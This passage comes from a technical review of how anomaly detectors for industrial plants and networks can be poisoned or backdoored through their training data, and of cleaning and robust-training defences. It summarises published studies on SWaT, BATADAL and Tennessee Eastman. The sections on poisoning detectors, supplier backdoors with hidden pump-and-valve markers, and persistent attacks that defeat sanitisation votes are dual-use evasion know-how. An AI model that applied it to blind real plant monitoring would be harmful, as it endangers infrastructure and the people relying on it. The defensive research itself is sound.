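The 2020 conclusion that these autoencoders can't easily be manipulated was therefore too broad, but the later success rates don't carry over directly to a well-configured detector. For four of the seven SWaT attacks, the 2021 study used a threshold of 0.2, so a reading could be wrong by a fifth of its normal range without raising an alarm. The researchers found that a threshold of 0.05 would have caused no false alarms on SWaT.

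### Which defences helped?

The later studies tested three defences. In the table, a "poisoned sample" is a stretch of false readings long enough to cover the signal's normal cycle, and the sequence length is the number of consecutive readings the autoencoder reconstructs together.

| Defence | Result | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Poisoning succeeded in 31 of 32 settings at 0.2 and in 14 of 24 at 0.1 | The two groups contained different attacks, and too low a threshold causes false alarms |
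| Longer sequences | Hiding one tank attack took 2 poisoned samples at a length of 2, and 19 at a length of 30 | F1-score for all SWaT attacks was 0.846 with single readings and 0.828 with 30 |
| Two detectors with different sequence lengths | Hiding an attack from both took 62 poisoned samples, compared with 8 and 5 for each alone | Tested only on artificial signals |

These defences slow poisoning, which gives the operator more time to notice it, but the poisoning can still succeed, as it eventually did against the pair of detectors.

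A second detector of a different type may be a better choice. Kravchik and colleagues designed poison for an autoencoder and then used it on a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns in a signal. The poison reduced the second network's error by a similar amount, but not enough to hide the attack in any of the 70 combinations they tried. An attacker who knew about both networks could design poison for the pair, but nobody in these studies tested that.

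### Could an attacker do this in a working plant?

In a running plant, unlike in recorded data, a false reading affects what happens next. If a sensor reports too much flow, the controller closes a valve, levels elsewhere change, and those changes may raise an alarm. The 2022 study examined this using the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. The researchers first poisoned the detector so that it wouldn't give a warning, then tried to force a shutdown by falsifying one sensor's readings.

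All four attacks they designed succeeded. Without poisoning, the detector raised between 73 and 349 alerts per attack. After poisoning, it raised none for three of the attacks. For the fourth it raised 71, but only just before the shutdown, too late to be of much use to an operator.

Poisoning the data took considerable work. The same false reading could shut the plant down or do nothing, depending on when it arrived, and the poisoning made an early shutdown more likely. The researchers therefore had to train one model to predict how the plant would respond and another to predict shutdowns. The data for the shutdown models ranged from 518 simulated cases for one attack to 19,537 for another. An intruder would need an accurate simulator, because running these trials on a working plant would be noticed. The more sophisticated of the two poisoning methods was too erratic to use here.

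Poisoning a detector can also take a long time. In some tests on artificial signals, the attacker had to add ten times as much poisoned data as there was original training data. The plant may change for ordinary reasons before an attack that long is finished, and the longer the attack runs, the more likely a human operator is to notice odd readings.

These are good reasons to think that poisoning a real plant is harder than poisoning a dataset, but weaker reasons to ignore the risk. The studies limited the attacker to one sensor, while someone with access to a whole site might control several. State-backed intruders can also wait, as Volt Typhoon's five-year intrusions showed.

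Another objection, raised by Walita, Erba and colleagues (2023) in *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, is that the attacker must know in advance what readings the later attack will produce in order to prepare the poison. They also tried to reproduce the poisoning on BATADAL and couldn't get comparable results. They then took models poisoned to hide one SWaT attack and tested them on the other six. The second attack also went undetected in 26 of 42 pairings, but 12 of those 26 involved two slow attacks that had produced only small errors before any poisoning. Without those two attacks, the figure is 14 of 30, so the full count may overstate how often rough knowledge of the later attack is enough.

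### What if the supplier trains the detector?

Someone who can edit the training file directly avoids many of these difficulties. Vendors of industrial detectors train them on data from the customer's plant, so a dishonest employee or a compromised supplier could add records without touching a sensor. Walita and colleagues tested this using a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes a model treat any record with a particular marker as normal. Their most effective markers were combinations of pump and valve states that never occur in normal operation.

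Across 14 attacks on BATADAL's simulated water network, the strongest version of the method cut average recall from 0.58 to 0.19. This figure is favorable to the attacker because it uses the best result found for each attack. On separate attack records, where the original detector caught almost everything, the same method reduced recall to between 0.44 and 0.55 over ten repetitions. When the attacker could change only the pumps and valves connected to one controller, average recall on the 14 attacks fell only to 0.52. The attacker also needs access during the attack itself, to insert the marker into the data on its way to the detector.

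A customer could easily accept a backdoored detector. On the original test data, without the marker, the strongest backdoor lowered accuracy only from 0.936 to 0.919. Recall fell much more, from 0.60 to 0.47, but a customer would notice this only by comparing the detector with a clean model. The customer could train a simple one in-house, on a copy of the data that the supplier has never handled.

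Walita and colleagues discuss several existing defences against backdoors but don't test them. One looks for records that produce an unusual pattern of activity inside the network. Another removes rarely used parts of the network, which they expect would make an autoencoder worse at rebuilding normal data.

A simpler check may be to flag any combination of pump and valve states that is missing from the operator's own records, before it reaches the detector. The simulated network has twelve pumps and valves that are either on or off, which allows 4,096 combinations, but only 88 occur in the normal training data, so an operator could list them. The check would catch every marker that uses an unlisted combination, but it would also raise a false alarm whenever the plant legitimately enters a new state. It wouldn't catch markers hidden in sensor readings, which also worked in the experiments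 but concealed fewer attacks.

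## Can attacks be found and removed before training?

Sanitisation means finding suspected attacks in the training data and removing them before fitting the final detector. This is difficult because finding attacks requires a good detector, which itself needs clean training data. Researchers have tried to solve this by training several rough detectors on parts of the archive, or by stopping one detector's training early, and then looking for records that give inconsistent results. These methods can clean an archive without labelled attacks, unlike the window search on UGR'16.

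### Voting by time slice

Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008) observed in *Casting out Demons* that a particular attack usually appears in the data for only a short time. So they cut an archive of network traffic into slices of a few hours and trained a small detector, called a micro-model, on each slice. An attack that falls within one slice can corrupt only the micro-model trained on that slice.

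Every micro-model then labels each record 0 for normal or 1 for abnormal, and the average of those labels is the record's score. The final detector trains only on records whose score is no higher than a voting threshold V.

Suppose there are 100 micro-models. If an attack occurs in five slices, the micro-models trained on those slices label it normal and the other 95 label it abnormal. Its score is 0.95, so the vote removes it. An attack that occurs in all 100 slices scores 0 and remains in the data. In general, an attack present in a share Np of the slices scores 1 − Np. The vote removes it if 1 − Np > V, which is equivalent to Cretu and colleagues' condition, 1 − V > Np.

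They got their best results with V between 0.15 and 0.45. The table shows what those two values would do, assuming that a micro-model accepts a pattern only if its own slice contained it:

| Pattern | Slices that contain it | Score | V = 0.15 | V = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attack | 5 | 0.95 | Removed | Removed |
| Weekly backup | 2 | 0.98 | Removed | Removed |
| Night-time pumping routine | 33 | 0.67 | Removed | Removed |
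| Frequent attack | 60 | 0.40 | Removed | Kept |
| Constant attack | 100 | 0 | Kept | Kept |

The vote measures only how widely a pattern is spread over time, so it can't distinguish an attack from a legitimate routine that is equally rare. Lowering V removes more of the frequent attacks, but also more data from normal operation.

Cretu and colleagues tested the method on 500 hours of real traffic to three university web servers. They built 100 micro-models from the first 300 hours, used them to clean the next 100 hours, and tested the final detector on the last 100. Their main detector, Anagram, stores the short byte sequences from its training data and flags a packet if too many of the packet's sequences are new. One copy of an attack in the training data is therefore enough to make Anagram treat later copies as normal.

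| Server | Attack packets detected, no cleaning | Attack packets detected, after cleaning | False-positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| www1 (student pages) | 0% | 100% | 0.07% → 0.10% |
| www (department site) | 0% | 100% | 0.01% → 0.34% |
| lists (mailing lists) | 0% | 100% | 0.04% → 0.10% |

On the department site, the rise in false alarms means roughly 2,200 in 100 hours instead of about 70, in a test that contained only 70 attack packets.

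The gain from 0% to 100% comes from a narrow test. The three test sets contained 250 attack packets in total, all from four attacks on the same web forum software, and the researchers point out that nobody can be sure of finding every attack in real traffic. Attacks in the training data also cause Anagram to miss attacks unusually easily, so it has more to gain from cleaning than most detectors. A second detector, Payl, compares how often each byte value occurs with the typical pattern for packets of the same length. On the student pages, cleaning raised Payl's detection rate from 0% to 77% but also raised its false-positive rate from 0.8% to 6.6%. On the mailing-list server, cleaning cut the false-positive rate from 64% to 2.4% because it removed a bad profile for packets of one length.

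Cretu and colleagues also chose V by checking which values detected the most attacks, which an operator without labels can't do. *Towards Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection Sensors* (Ciocarlie, 2010), a doctoral thesis by the same lead researcher under a later name, sets both V and the slice length from the data alone. A slice ends when few new byte sequences are arriving, which took about 2 hours 20 minutes on average. To set V, the program uses only the packets that at least one micro-model rejects. For each possible V, it calculates the share of those packets that the vote keeps and subtracts V, then picks the V that gives the largest difference. For example, if V = 0.35 keeps 90% of them, the difference is 0.55. Raising V to 0.60 might keep 92%, but the difference would fall to 0.32.

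With these automatic settings, Anagram detected 93% of the attack packets on the student pages and 100% on the mailing-list server, with false-positive rates of 0.16% and 0.10%. The automatically chosen values of V were 0.35 and 0.02, so a value that suits one server may suit another poorly. If the margin is small for every V, the micro-models aren't separating the packets into two distinct groups, and the operator should distrust the cleaning.

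### When the attack never stops

Cretu and colleagues tested a persistent attack by putting one of the four attacks into every slice and into the data they were cleaning. Detection fell from 100% to 29% on the student pages, 38% on the department site and 36% on the mailing-list server. The false-positive rate didn't rise on any of them, so an operator would have had no warning.

With three-hour slices and V at 0.45, an intruder whose activity recurs in every slice can defeat the vote by staying for 55 of the 100 slices, or just under seven days. That is about half the two-week median dwell time in Mandiant's 2025 investigations. A longer archive would help against some intruders, but not against one who has been inside for longer than the company keeps its logs.

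The vote can still remove some traces of a long intrusion, because it depends on how often a particular activity recurs. For example, almost no slice would contain Volt Typhoon's occasional copying of a password database, so the vote would remove it if it looked unusual to the other micro-models. It might not look unusual, though, because the group used valid accounts. Routine logins with a stolen account would be even harder to remove because they could appear in most slices, as could the readings of a water-level sensor that an intruder has made to read slightly low all year.

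Attacks that are present throughout the training data are easier to remove if they keep changing form. The changes hide them from a search for known signatures, but also keep the models from learning to treat them as normal. Cretu and colleagues generated 2,100 versions of an attack program with a tool that rewrites the code each time, and spread 2,000 of them over the 100 slices. All the micro-models still rejected the remaining 100 versions, because on average 82% of their byte sequences were new.

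Cretu and colleagues proposed cross-site sanitisation for attacks that don't change. Each site trains a second model on the packets its own vote has removed, and shares this "abnormal model" with other sites. A site where the attack fills every slice can then find it using the abnormal model from a site where the attack was brief. In tests on three servers, one server at a time had a persistent attack that the other two had caught. Sharing the models raised average detection on the affected server from between 45% and 52% to 100%.

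The fastest way to use a shared model is to delete all of its byte sequences from the local one, which took less than half a minute. This also deleted sequences that were normal locally, and false-positive rates roughly doubled or more than doubled, for example from 0.27% to 0.71% on the department site. Checking each training packet against the shared models and then retraining avoided the extra false alarms but took between 11 and 33 minutes, which is still a reasonable time for a job that an operator does occasionally.

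Sharing works only if at least one partner has caught the attack. Cretu and colleagues argue that only an attacker with considerable resources could keep up the same attack at every site. This is less reassuring for a power company facing a state-backed group than for a university. A dishonest partner could also damage everyone else's detector by sharing a model of legitimate traffic, a problem the researchers leave open.

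A bigger obstacle for infrastructure is that the attack has to look the same at every site. An exploit aimed at one piece of forum software contains nearly the same bytes wherever it is used, but an intruder who uses each victim's own accounts and tools leaves different traces at each site. Activity that is suspicious at one utility may be routine maintenance at another. Process data are even harder to share, because a dangerous combination of flows in one plant could be normal in a plant with larger tanks.

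### Instability in early training

*Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) presents Bopeto, a cleaning method that uses one autoencoder instead of many micro-models. It relies on the idea that the autoencoder's reconstruction of an attack tends to fluctuate early in training, while its reconstruction of a normal record improves more steadily.

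The program trains the autoencoder for only ten epochs, or passes through the data. After each epoch it calculates the cosine similarity between every record and its reconstruction. This is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If s_t is the similarity after epoch t, the change is

δ_t = s_t − s_(t−1)

and the record's final score is the standard deviation of its changes. An isolation forest then looks for unusual values among these scores, and the program deletes the records it flags. Any kind of detector can train on what is left.

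Suppose a normal record has similarities of 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98 over five epochs. Every change is 0.02, so the standard deviation is 0. An attack with similarities of 0.50, 0.80, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.85 has changes of 0.30, −0.20, 0.30 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of about 0.22. The score measures instability rather than error, so an attack that the autoencoder learns slowly but steadily also gets a score near zero. This could plausibly happen with 1,200 nearly identical records from one long attack. Cosine similarity also ignores size, since doubling every number in a record leaves its direction unchanged.

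Masakuna and colleagues tested Bopeto with eight detectors on ten datasets, four of them image datasets. The rest covered network traffic, card fraud and heartbeats, but none came from an industrial plant. They contaminated each training set at nine levels, cleaned it, and compared detectors trained on the original and cleaned versions. Cleaning removed every attack in the best cases, kept at least 90% of the normal records, and raised the F1-score by 11.2% on average.

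The gains varied greatly between detectors. LOF gained about 0.26 on average, while a plain autoencoder gained less than 0.04 and didn't improve at all on several datasets. This fits the finding by Ozbek and colleagues that LOF was among the most fragile detectors on SWaT, which gives it the most to gain from cleaning. An operator who has chosen a more tolerant detector should expect a smaller improvement.

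The average is also more reliable than the results for individual datasets. The paper reports the gains in two tables. Seven detectors appear in both, and for five of them the two tables list the same gains under different datasets.

Bopeto had trouble when attacks made up more than about 23% of the training data. On the intrusion dataset IDS, the scores of normal and attack records overlapped, although most detectors still improved after cleaning. Bopeto also flagged some records in datasets that contained no attacks. Most of the normal records it deleted by mistake lay in or near sparse regions, where a plant's less common operating states would probably lie.

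### Does the isolation forest assume a contamination ratio?

Masakuna and colleagues present Bopeto as a method that doesn't need to know the contamination ratio. But its last step still requires a threshold for how unusual a record's score must be before the record is deleted. They write that an isolation forest estimates the ratio internally if none is supplied, and they don't say which setting they used.

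The most common software works a little differently. *IsolationForest*, the manual page for the version in the widely used Python library scikit-learn, describes two options, neither of which estimates how many attacks there are. The user can set the share of training records to flag. Otherwise, the program flags every record whose anomaly score is above 0.5.

Before version 0.22, the default ratio was 10%, so the program would flag about 10,000 of 100,000 records however many were attacks. Removing the flagged records would discard at least 8,000 normal ones if the data contained 2,000 attacks, and would leave at least 10,000 attacks behind if it contained 20,000.

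The fixed score is better because the number of flagged records can vary with the data. But it still assumes that attacks are sparse enough for a few random cuts to isolate them. If attacks make up 30% of the archive and their instability scores are similar, they mask one another. This may be part of the reason Bopeto performed poorly above 23%. In a clean archive, the most extreme normal records can still exceed the fixed score, which fits the finding that Bopeto flagged records in clean data.

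So the default assumes a low ratio, but not a specific one unless the software is old. Masakuna and colleagues also tried LOF and a one-class SVM for the last step, along with three types of autoencoder, and found no significant differences in the final F1-scores. That suggests the choice of method isn't critical, but they all need a cut-off.

An operator who can't estimate the ratio can test how much it matters by cleaning the data at several assumed ratios and comparing the results. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026), which looked for wrong labels in a dataset of phone apps without knowing the true ratio, reported results at five assumed ratios from 1% to 20%. On 100,000 records, those ratios would remove between 1,000 and 20,000. If the final detector behaves much the same after each cleaning, the choice of ratio is probably not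 important. If the results differ widely, somebody needs to look at the disputed records.

### Sub-models trained on random subsets

Zhang and colleagues, who explained why networks learn normal patterns first, also used this bias to clean training sets of factory photographs. They divide the images at random into five subsets and train a sub-model on each. All five sub-models then score every image. An image of a normal product gets a low score from all five, while an image of an unusual scratch was in the training data of only one, so the other four tend to give it a high score. The program averages the five scores, keeps the 40% of images with the lowest averages, and trains the final detector on those.

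Five subsets worked better than one, three or seven. With fewer subsets, each sub-model was trained on more of the defects, and with seven, each had too few normal images to learn from.

The method resembles the vote among micro-models, but it splits the data randomly instead of by time. Suppose an attack leaves 1,200 nearly identical records in a plant's archive. Each of the five random subsets will contain about 240 of them, so all five sub-models can learn the attack and give it a low anomaly score. If the archive were split by time among 100 micro-models, only one or two would train on those records. Random subsets make sense for defects that differ from one another, but for a continuous attack on a plant they remove the disagreement between sub-models that the method depends on.

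The benchmark, Real-IAD, has 150,000 images of 30 products. The table gives the AUC, in percent, for detecting defective images with this method and two of its competitors. PatchCore stores features of normal images for comparison, and SoftPatch is designed for contaminated data.

| Contamination ratio | Sub-model screening | SoftPatch | PatchCore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.4 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| 10% | 91.5 | 90.9 | 90.4 |
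| 20% | 89.8 | 90.5 | 89.5 |
| 40% | 87.0 | 89.3 | 88.1 |

The new method had the highest score at 10% contamination, but it also had the highest score on clean data, and its score fell more than the other two methods' scores as contamination rose. Much of its advantage may therefore come from Dinomaly, the recent detector it is built on. The comparison doesn't include Dinomaly trained on the contaminated images without screening, which would show how much the cleaning adds. The evidence that the sub-models help with screening is more direct, since splitting the data left fewer defective images in the cleaned set than using a single model did.

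### The cost of discarding rare normal data

Suppose an archive has 98,000 normal records and 2,000 attack records. A cleaning method removes 90% of the attacks and 10% of the normal records, so 200 attacks and 88,200 normal records remain. The contamination ratio falls from 2% to 200/88,400, or 0.23%, but the operator has discarded 9,800 normal records, more than five for every attack removed.

Losing those 9,800 records could do much more harm than losing a random sample of the same size, because cleaning methods remove the records that look most unusual. These may include legitimate states such as start-up, maintenance or emergency shutdown. At one record a minute, the archive covers about ten weeks, so a weekly half-hour start-up would supply about 300 records, all of which could easily be among the 9,800. The final detector would then never have trained on a start-up and might raise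 an alarm at every one.

Keeping only the most normal-looking 40%, as the image method does, would discard at least 58,000 of the 98,000 normal records. Losing that much data is tolerable when a factory has thousands of photographs of the same part, but in a plant's history it could remove every record of some operating modes.

Cleaning can also make the threshold too low. Suppose the method removes the most unusual 10% of normal records and the operator then sets the threshold so that 1% of the remaining ones exceed it. If the detector ranks normal records in the same order as the cleaning method did, the false-positive rate on new data will be 10.9% instead of 1%, because the detector will flag the most unusual 10% of normal records plus 1% of the other 90%. At one record a minute, that is 157 false alarms a day instead of the expected 14.

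The benefit of cleaning depends on which detector is then trained on the data. With 0.23% contamination, about half of the 256-record trees in an isolation forest would contain an attack record. A nearest-neighbour detector trained on a sample of 50,000 would still contain about 113 attack records, and five near-copies of an attack are enough to make it miss that attack. The attacks left after cleaning are also likely to be the ones that looked most normal or were repeated most often, rather than a random sample.

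When attacks are rarer, the same method removes more normal records for each attack. In an archive with 100 attack records out of 100,000, it would remove 90 attacks and 9,990 normal records, or 111 normal records for each attack.

Cretu and colleagues removed rare normal data deliberately. They argue that patterns such as the random part of a web cookie carry no useful information about normal traffic and only make the model too permissive. They could tolerate the resulting false alarms because they proposed sending each flagged request to a heavily monitored copy of the server to check whether it was an attack. The copy might take 44 times as long to answer, but the detector flagged so few requests on the student pages that the average delay there would rise by only about 4%. A water company can't test a suspicious valve command on a spare treatment plant, although a good simulator might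 work in some cases.

Legitimate changes cause a similar problem. If a plant installs a new pump in the last week of the archive, nearly all the micro-models will reject its records. Ciocarlie addressed this by continually replacing the oldest micro-models with new ones, which kept alerts to about 1% of traffic, compared with 7% for a model that was never updated. But a persistent intruder can then outlast every micro-model from before the break-in.

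Setting suspicious records aside is safer than deleting them. Engineers can compare them with maintenance and start-up logs, restore the events they can explain, and investigate the rest. Similar outside information helped in one of Ciocarlie's experiments, where removing requests that the web server had answered with an error reduced false alerts from 181 to 120. Reviewing 11,600 records one by one would be a large job, but in a plant many of them will come from the same few events, so an engineer can often accept or reject hundreds at once.

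## Can a detector be trained to tolerate attacks in its data?

An operator can use a training method that tolerates some attacks instead of cleaning the archive first. Some methods limit the influence of a suspicious record, some give it less weight, and some treat it as a likely attack and learn from it. One method leaves training unchanged and corrects the anomaly score afterwards.

### Limiting a record's influence

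The oldest approach is to describe normal operation with estimates that a minority of bad records can't move far. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD), one of the eleven detectors in the SWaT comparison, searches for the h records out of n that form the most compact cloud. It measures compactness by the determinant of the covariance matrix, which grows with the volume of the ellipsoid around the cloud. A record's anomaly score is its distance from the cloud's centre, relative to how much the chosen records vary in that direction. With p columns of data, *Detection and treatment of outliers for multivariate robust loss reserving* (2022) gives the permitted range for h as

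(n + p + 1)/2 ≤ h ≤ n

A smaller h makes the estimate more robust. For a covariance matrix, *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) defines the breakdown value as the smallest share of outliers that can stretch the ellipsoid to infinite length in some direction or flatten it to zero thickness. The MCD reaches 50% at the smallest h, and no estimator that rescales and rotates with the data can have a higher breakdown value.

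But a small h can make the detector badly misjudge normal records in a plant with several operating states. The water tank has four, each covering a quarter of the records. With h at about half the records, the most compact subset is two neighbouring states, such as filling and both pipes shut, because two tight clusters lie along a line and their ellipsoid has almost no volume. With each column rescaled from 0 to 1, a frozen-level attack lies 0.45 from that line, while ordinary draining lies 1.10 from it. The detector would therefore rank half of normal operation as more suspicious than the attack.

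With h at three quarters, the chosen records cover three states, which is enough to determine the plane containing all four. The frozen record therefore stands out again, but the tolerance for contamination falls from about 50% to about 25%.

Equipment that rarely changes state causes a similar problem. If a backup pump is off in more than half of the records, the determinant can be zero, which makes the distances meaningless. *Applications of robust estimators of covariance in examination of inter-laboratory study data* (2018) points out that the determinant is also zero for every subset if there are at least as many columns as records in the subset, but this is no concern with 44 columns and 50,000 records.

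On SWaT, MCD lost nearly three times as much of its F1-score to contamination as ordinary PCA did, although attacks never made up more than a tenth of the training set. Ozbek and colleagues used the default subset size and didn't investigate the cause. Multiple operating states and rarely used equipment are plausible explanations, since the researchers had to remove seven columns that never changed.

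Robust PCA applies the same idea to the directions that PCA keeps, as ANTIDOTE did for network traffic. Another version splits the data table X into L + S, where L contains a few patterns shared by many records and S contains isolated departures from them. A single false reading fits in S. An attack that changes many columns in the same way for hours is harder to separate, because hundreds of similar departures can end up in L as another shared pattern.

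Nkashama and colleagues limited the influence of attacks on an autoencoder by adding a penalty to its training. The network compresses a record x into a short list of numbers z, called its code, and rebuilds the record from that code as x̂. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z − c‖²

The first term is the usual reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalises codes far from a centre c that the network learns during training.

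The penalty discourages the network from learning attacks as a separate group. Suppose the network could cut an attack's reconstruction error from 6 to 1 by giving it a code at a distance of 3 from the centre. This would lower an ordinary autoencoder's loss by 5. With λ at 1, it also adds a penalty of 9, so the total loss is lower if the network reconstructs the attack badly. The method doesn't require knowing the contamination ratio, but someone has to choose λ.

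In theory, this protection is weak. For any given set of codes, the centre that minimises the loss is their average, which even a tiny fraction of extreme codes can move arbitrarily far. The network could also avoid most of the penalty by making every code ten times smaller and scaling them up again in its second half. In practice, however, the penalty raised the autoencoder's F1-score at 12% contamination from 0.81 to 0.92 on NSL-KDD and from 0.23 to 0.42 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The same method reached 0.63 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with clean training data, and the contaminated score is probably lower because some of that dataset's attacks overlap with normal traffic. An attack whose code is close to those of normal records incurs almost no penalty.

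### Reweighting and reselecting records

Kim, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *An Iterative Method for Unsupervised Robust Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, proposed a method called IAD, which trains a detector in rounds. In the first round every record counts equally. After each round, the program calculates the anomaly scores and turns each score s into a weight for the next round:

w = 1 / (1 + exp(k(s − m)))

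Here m is the median score. In their experiments, k was 4 divided by the smaller of two gaps, from the lowest score to the median and from the median to the highest score. Suppose the lowest score in an archive is 0.2, the median is 1.0 and the highest is 15. The smaller gap is 0.8, so k is 5:

| Record | Anomaly score | Weight in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| Most typical record | 0.2 | 0.98 |
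| Median record | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Plant start-up | 1.8 | 0.02 |
| Attack | 15 | 0.00 |

IAD has the advantage of not needing the contamination ratio. But even when the archive is clean, half of the records get a weight of 0.5 or less, and the start-up in this example has almost as little influence as the attack. If an attack repeats often enough for the network to learn it early, it could score below the median. It would then get more weight than most normal records, and the network might learn it even better in the next round.

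The program also needs a rule for when to stop, since more rounds can make detection worse. It counts how many records cross the middle of the ranking between one round and the next, and keeps the model from the round with the fewest crossings. On average, this achieved 58.7% of the improvement available from the best round, which could only have been identified with labels. Always stopping at the fifth round achieved 46.1%. The rule can still choose a round whose ranking is stable but wrong.

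Kim and colleagues tested IAD on five tabular datasets with contamination ratios from 1.2% to 31.6%. It worked best with Deep SVDD, a network that learns to place normal records close to a central point. On Cardio, a medical dataset, Deep SVDD's AUC rose from 0.645 to 0.853. An autoencoder's AUC rose from 0.886 to 0.999 on a satellite dataset but fell from 0.707 to 0.687 on Cardio. On two image datasets, no detector's AUC changed by more than 0.022. None of these datasets came from a plant or a computer network.

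DUAD, one of the detectors in the network-traffic experiments, repeatedly reselects its training data instead. It trains an autoencoder for a while, groups all the records into clusters, and continues training on the clusters with low variance. Each selection draws from the whole archive, so a normal record left out of one round can return in a later one. But repeated clustering is slow on large datasets, and someone has to set the variance threshold.

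DUAD depends on attacks varying more than normal records do. The 1,200 records left by a frozen water level are nearly identical, so they would form one of the tightest clusters in the archive, and DUAD would probably keep them. On NSL-KDD at 12% contamination, plain DUAD scored slightly below a plain autoencoder, and DUAD did well only with the penalty on codes, so clustering doesn't explain the good results there.

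### Guessing which records are attacks

Reweighting can at best make a detector ignore attacks. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*, developed a method, LOE, that tries to learn from them as well. It gives each record x_i a hidden label y_i, which is 0 for normal and 1 for anomalous, and uses two losses. Minimising L_n teaches the network to treat a record as normal, and minimising L_a teaches it to treat the record as an anomaly. For N records, the joint loss is

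L(θ, y) = Σ [(1 − y_i) L_n(x_i) + y_i L_a(x_i)]

where θ stands for the network's parameters. The labels have to satisfy Σ y_i = qN, where q is the share of attacks that the operator assumes. Without this constraint, the program could label every record the same way.

The program alternates between guessing the labels and training the network:

1. It ranks the records by L_n − L_a and labels the top share q as anomalies.
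2. It keeps those labels fixed and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the joint loss.

Repeating these steps eventually produces a stable solution, but its labels may be wrong. The finished detector scores new records with L_n alone, because future attacks may not resemble those in the archive.

This example shows one Deep SVDD update on five records. With q at 20%, one record gets the anomaly label. If d is a record's distance from the central point, L_n is d² and L_a is 1/d². For simplicity, each distance moves separately, by a tenth of the slope of its loss, although in a real network all the distances depend on the same parameters.

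| Record | d | L_n − L_a | Label | New d, hard version | New d, soft version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, normal | 0.50 | −3.75 | Normal | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B, normal | 0.80 | −0.92 | Normal | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| C, normal | 1.00 | 0.00 | Normal | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| D, start-up | 1.50 | 1.81 | Normal | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| E, attack | 2.00 | 3.75 | Anomaly | 2.03 | 1.81 |

In the hard version, suspected attacks get a label of 1, and the update pushes E away from the centre. In the soft version they get 0.5, so the program minimises an equal mixture of both losses. E then moves inwards but would stop at a distance of 1, where the mixture is lowest. Ordinary training would have moved E to 1.60 in this step and would keep pulling it towards the centre.

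If the operator assumes that 40% of the records are attacks, D, a legitimate start-up, also gets the anomaly label. The hard version then pushes D outwards, to 1.56. The soft version still pulls it in, to 1.38, but more slowly than if it had the normal label. If the operator's guess is too low, some real attacks get the normal label and training pulls them in.

Qiu and colleagues tested the effect of guessing the share of anomalies wrongly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with one kind of object treated as normal and the others as anomalies. When the guess was off by five percentage points, the hard version's AUC fell by at most 0.014. Both versions always did better than training that ignored the contamination. With 10% contamination and the correct share, both reached an AUC of 0.949, compared with 0.913 for ignoring the contamination, 0.935 for filtering out suspected anomalies,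 and 0.957 for training on clean data.

The results on 30 tabular datasets were also good overall, but the contamination there was easier to find than a repeated attack would be. Qiu and colleagues made it by adding random noise to anomalies from the test set, and the noise had the same variance as the anomalies. This scatters the records, whereas a continuous attack on a plant leaves hundreds of similar ones. Even so, the hard version lowered one detector's F1-score on KDDRev, an intrusion dataset, from 0.98 to 0.89, while the soft version scored 0.99.

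Their video experiment is probably closer to a plant's archive, because consecutive frames are very similar. The detector looked for unusual events, such as vehicles on a pedestrian walkway. The table gives the AUC:

| Contamination ratio | Ignore the contamination | Filter out suspected anomalies | LOE, hard | LOE, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.852 | 0.827 | 0.823 | 0.868 |
| 20% | 0.760 | 0.749 | 0.596 | 0.792 |
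| 30% | 0.666 | 0.693 | 0.568 | 0.715 |

At all three levels, the hard version did worse than making no correction. Qiu and colleagues warn that it can overfit when it misclassifies normal records as anomalies, which may have happened here. An operator trying LOE should therefore start with the soft version.

Attacks that resemble normal operation cause two errors, even when the operator assumes the right share of attacks in the training data. The number of anomaly labels is fixed, so for every attack that ranks too low to be labeled an anomaly, a normal record gets the label instead. The detector then learns to accept the attack and to treat a legitimate but unusual state as suspicious.

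Random variation can cause similar errors, because the program applies the constraint to each small batch of training data separately. If attacks make up 1% of an archive and each batch has 200 records, the program labels two records per batch as anomalies. About 13% of the batches contain no attacks, so both labels in those batches are wrong. Larger batches reduce the problem.

### Correcting the score after training

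All of these methods require control over the training, which an operator who buys a finished detector may not have. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* presents EPHAD, which needs only the detector's scores and a second source of evidence about each new record. If f is the probability density learned from contaminated data, the corrected density is

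f_new(x) = f(x) exp(T(x)/β) / Z

The evidence T(x) is higher for records that look normal, β controls how much influence it has, and Z makes the total probability equal 1. For a detector that produces scores, this amounts to simple subtraction:

new anomaly score = old anomaly score − T(x)/β

Suppose a contaminated detector gives normal filling a score of 1.0 and a frozen water level a score of 0.8, so the attack looks more normal than filling. A rule comparing the level with the flows gives filling a T of 0.9 and the frozen level a T of 0.2. With β at 0.5, the default in the experiments, the new scores are −0.8 for filling and 0.4 for the attack, so filling now correctly looks more normal. With β at 5, the scores are 0.82 and 0.76, and the attack still looks more normal.

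EPHAD doesn't need the contamination ratio, but it needs evidence that the same attacks haven't distorted. For a plant, physical rules are the obvious source. For images, the experiments used CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions from the web, to compare each image with phrases such as "damaged" or "flawless". For tabular data, they used LOF or an isolation forest on the test records themselves. Using the test records avoids the contaminated archive, but a long attack could make up enough of them to look normal. It also requires a batch of new records, which is awkward if an alarm has to sound within seconds.

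The evidence has to be fairly accurate on normal records too. The paper proves that the correction brings the learned distribution closer to the true normal one exactly when the average of T(x)/β over normal records exceeds log Z. Suppose attacks make up 10% of the data, β is 0.5, and a rule gives T = 0 to every attack and, by mistake, to some normal records, and T = 1 to the rest. If the rule is wrong on 5% of normal records, the average is 1.90 and log Z is 1.87, so the correction helps. If it is wrong on 10% of them, the average is 1.80 and log Z is 1.82, so the correction doesn't help. The ranking could still improve, but the guarantee no longer applies.

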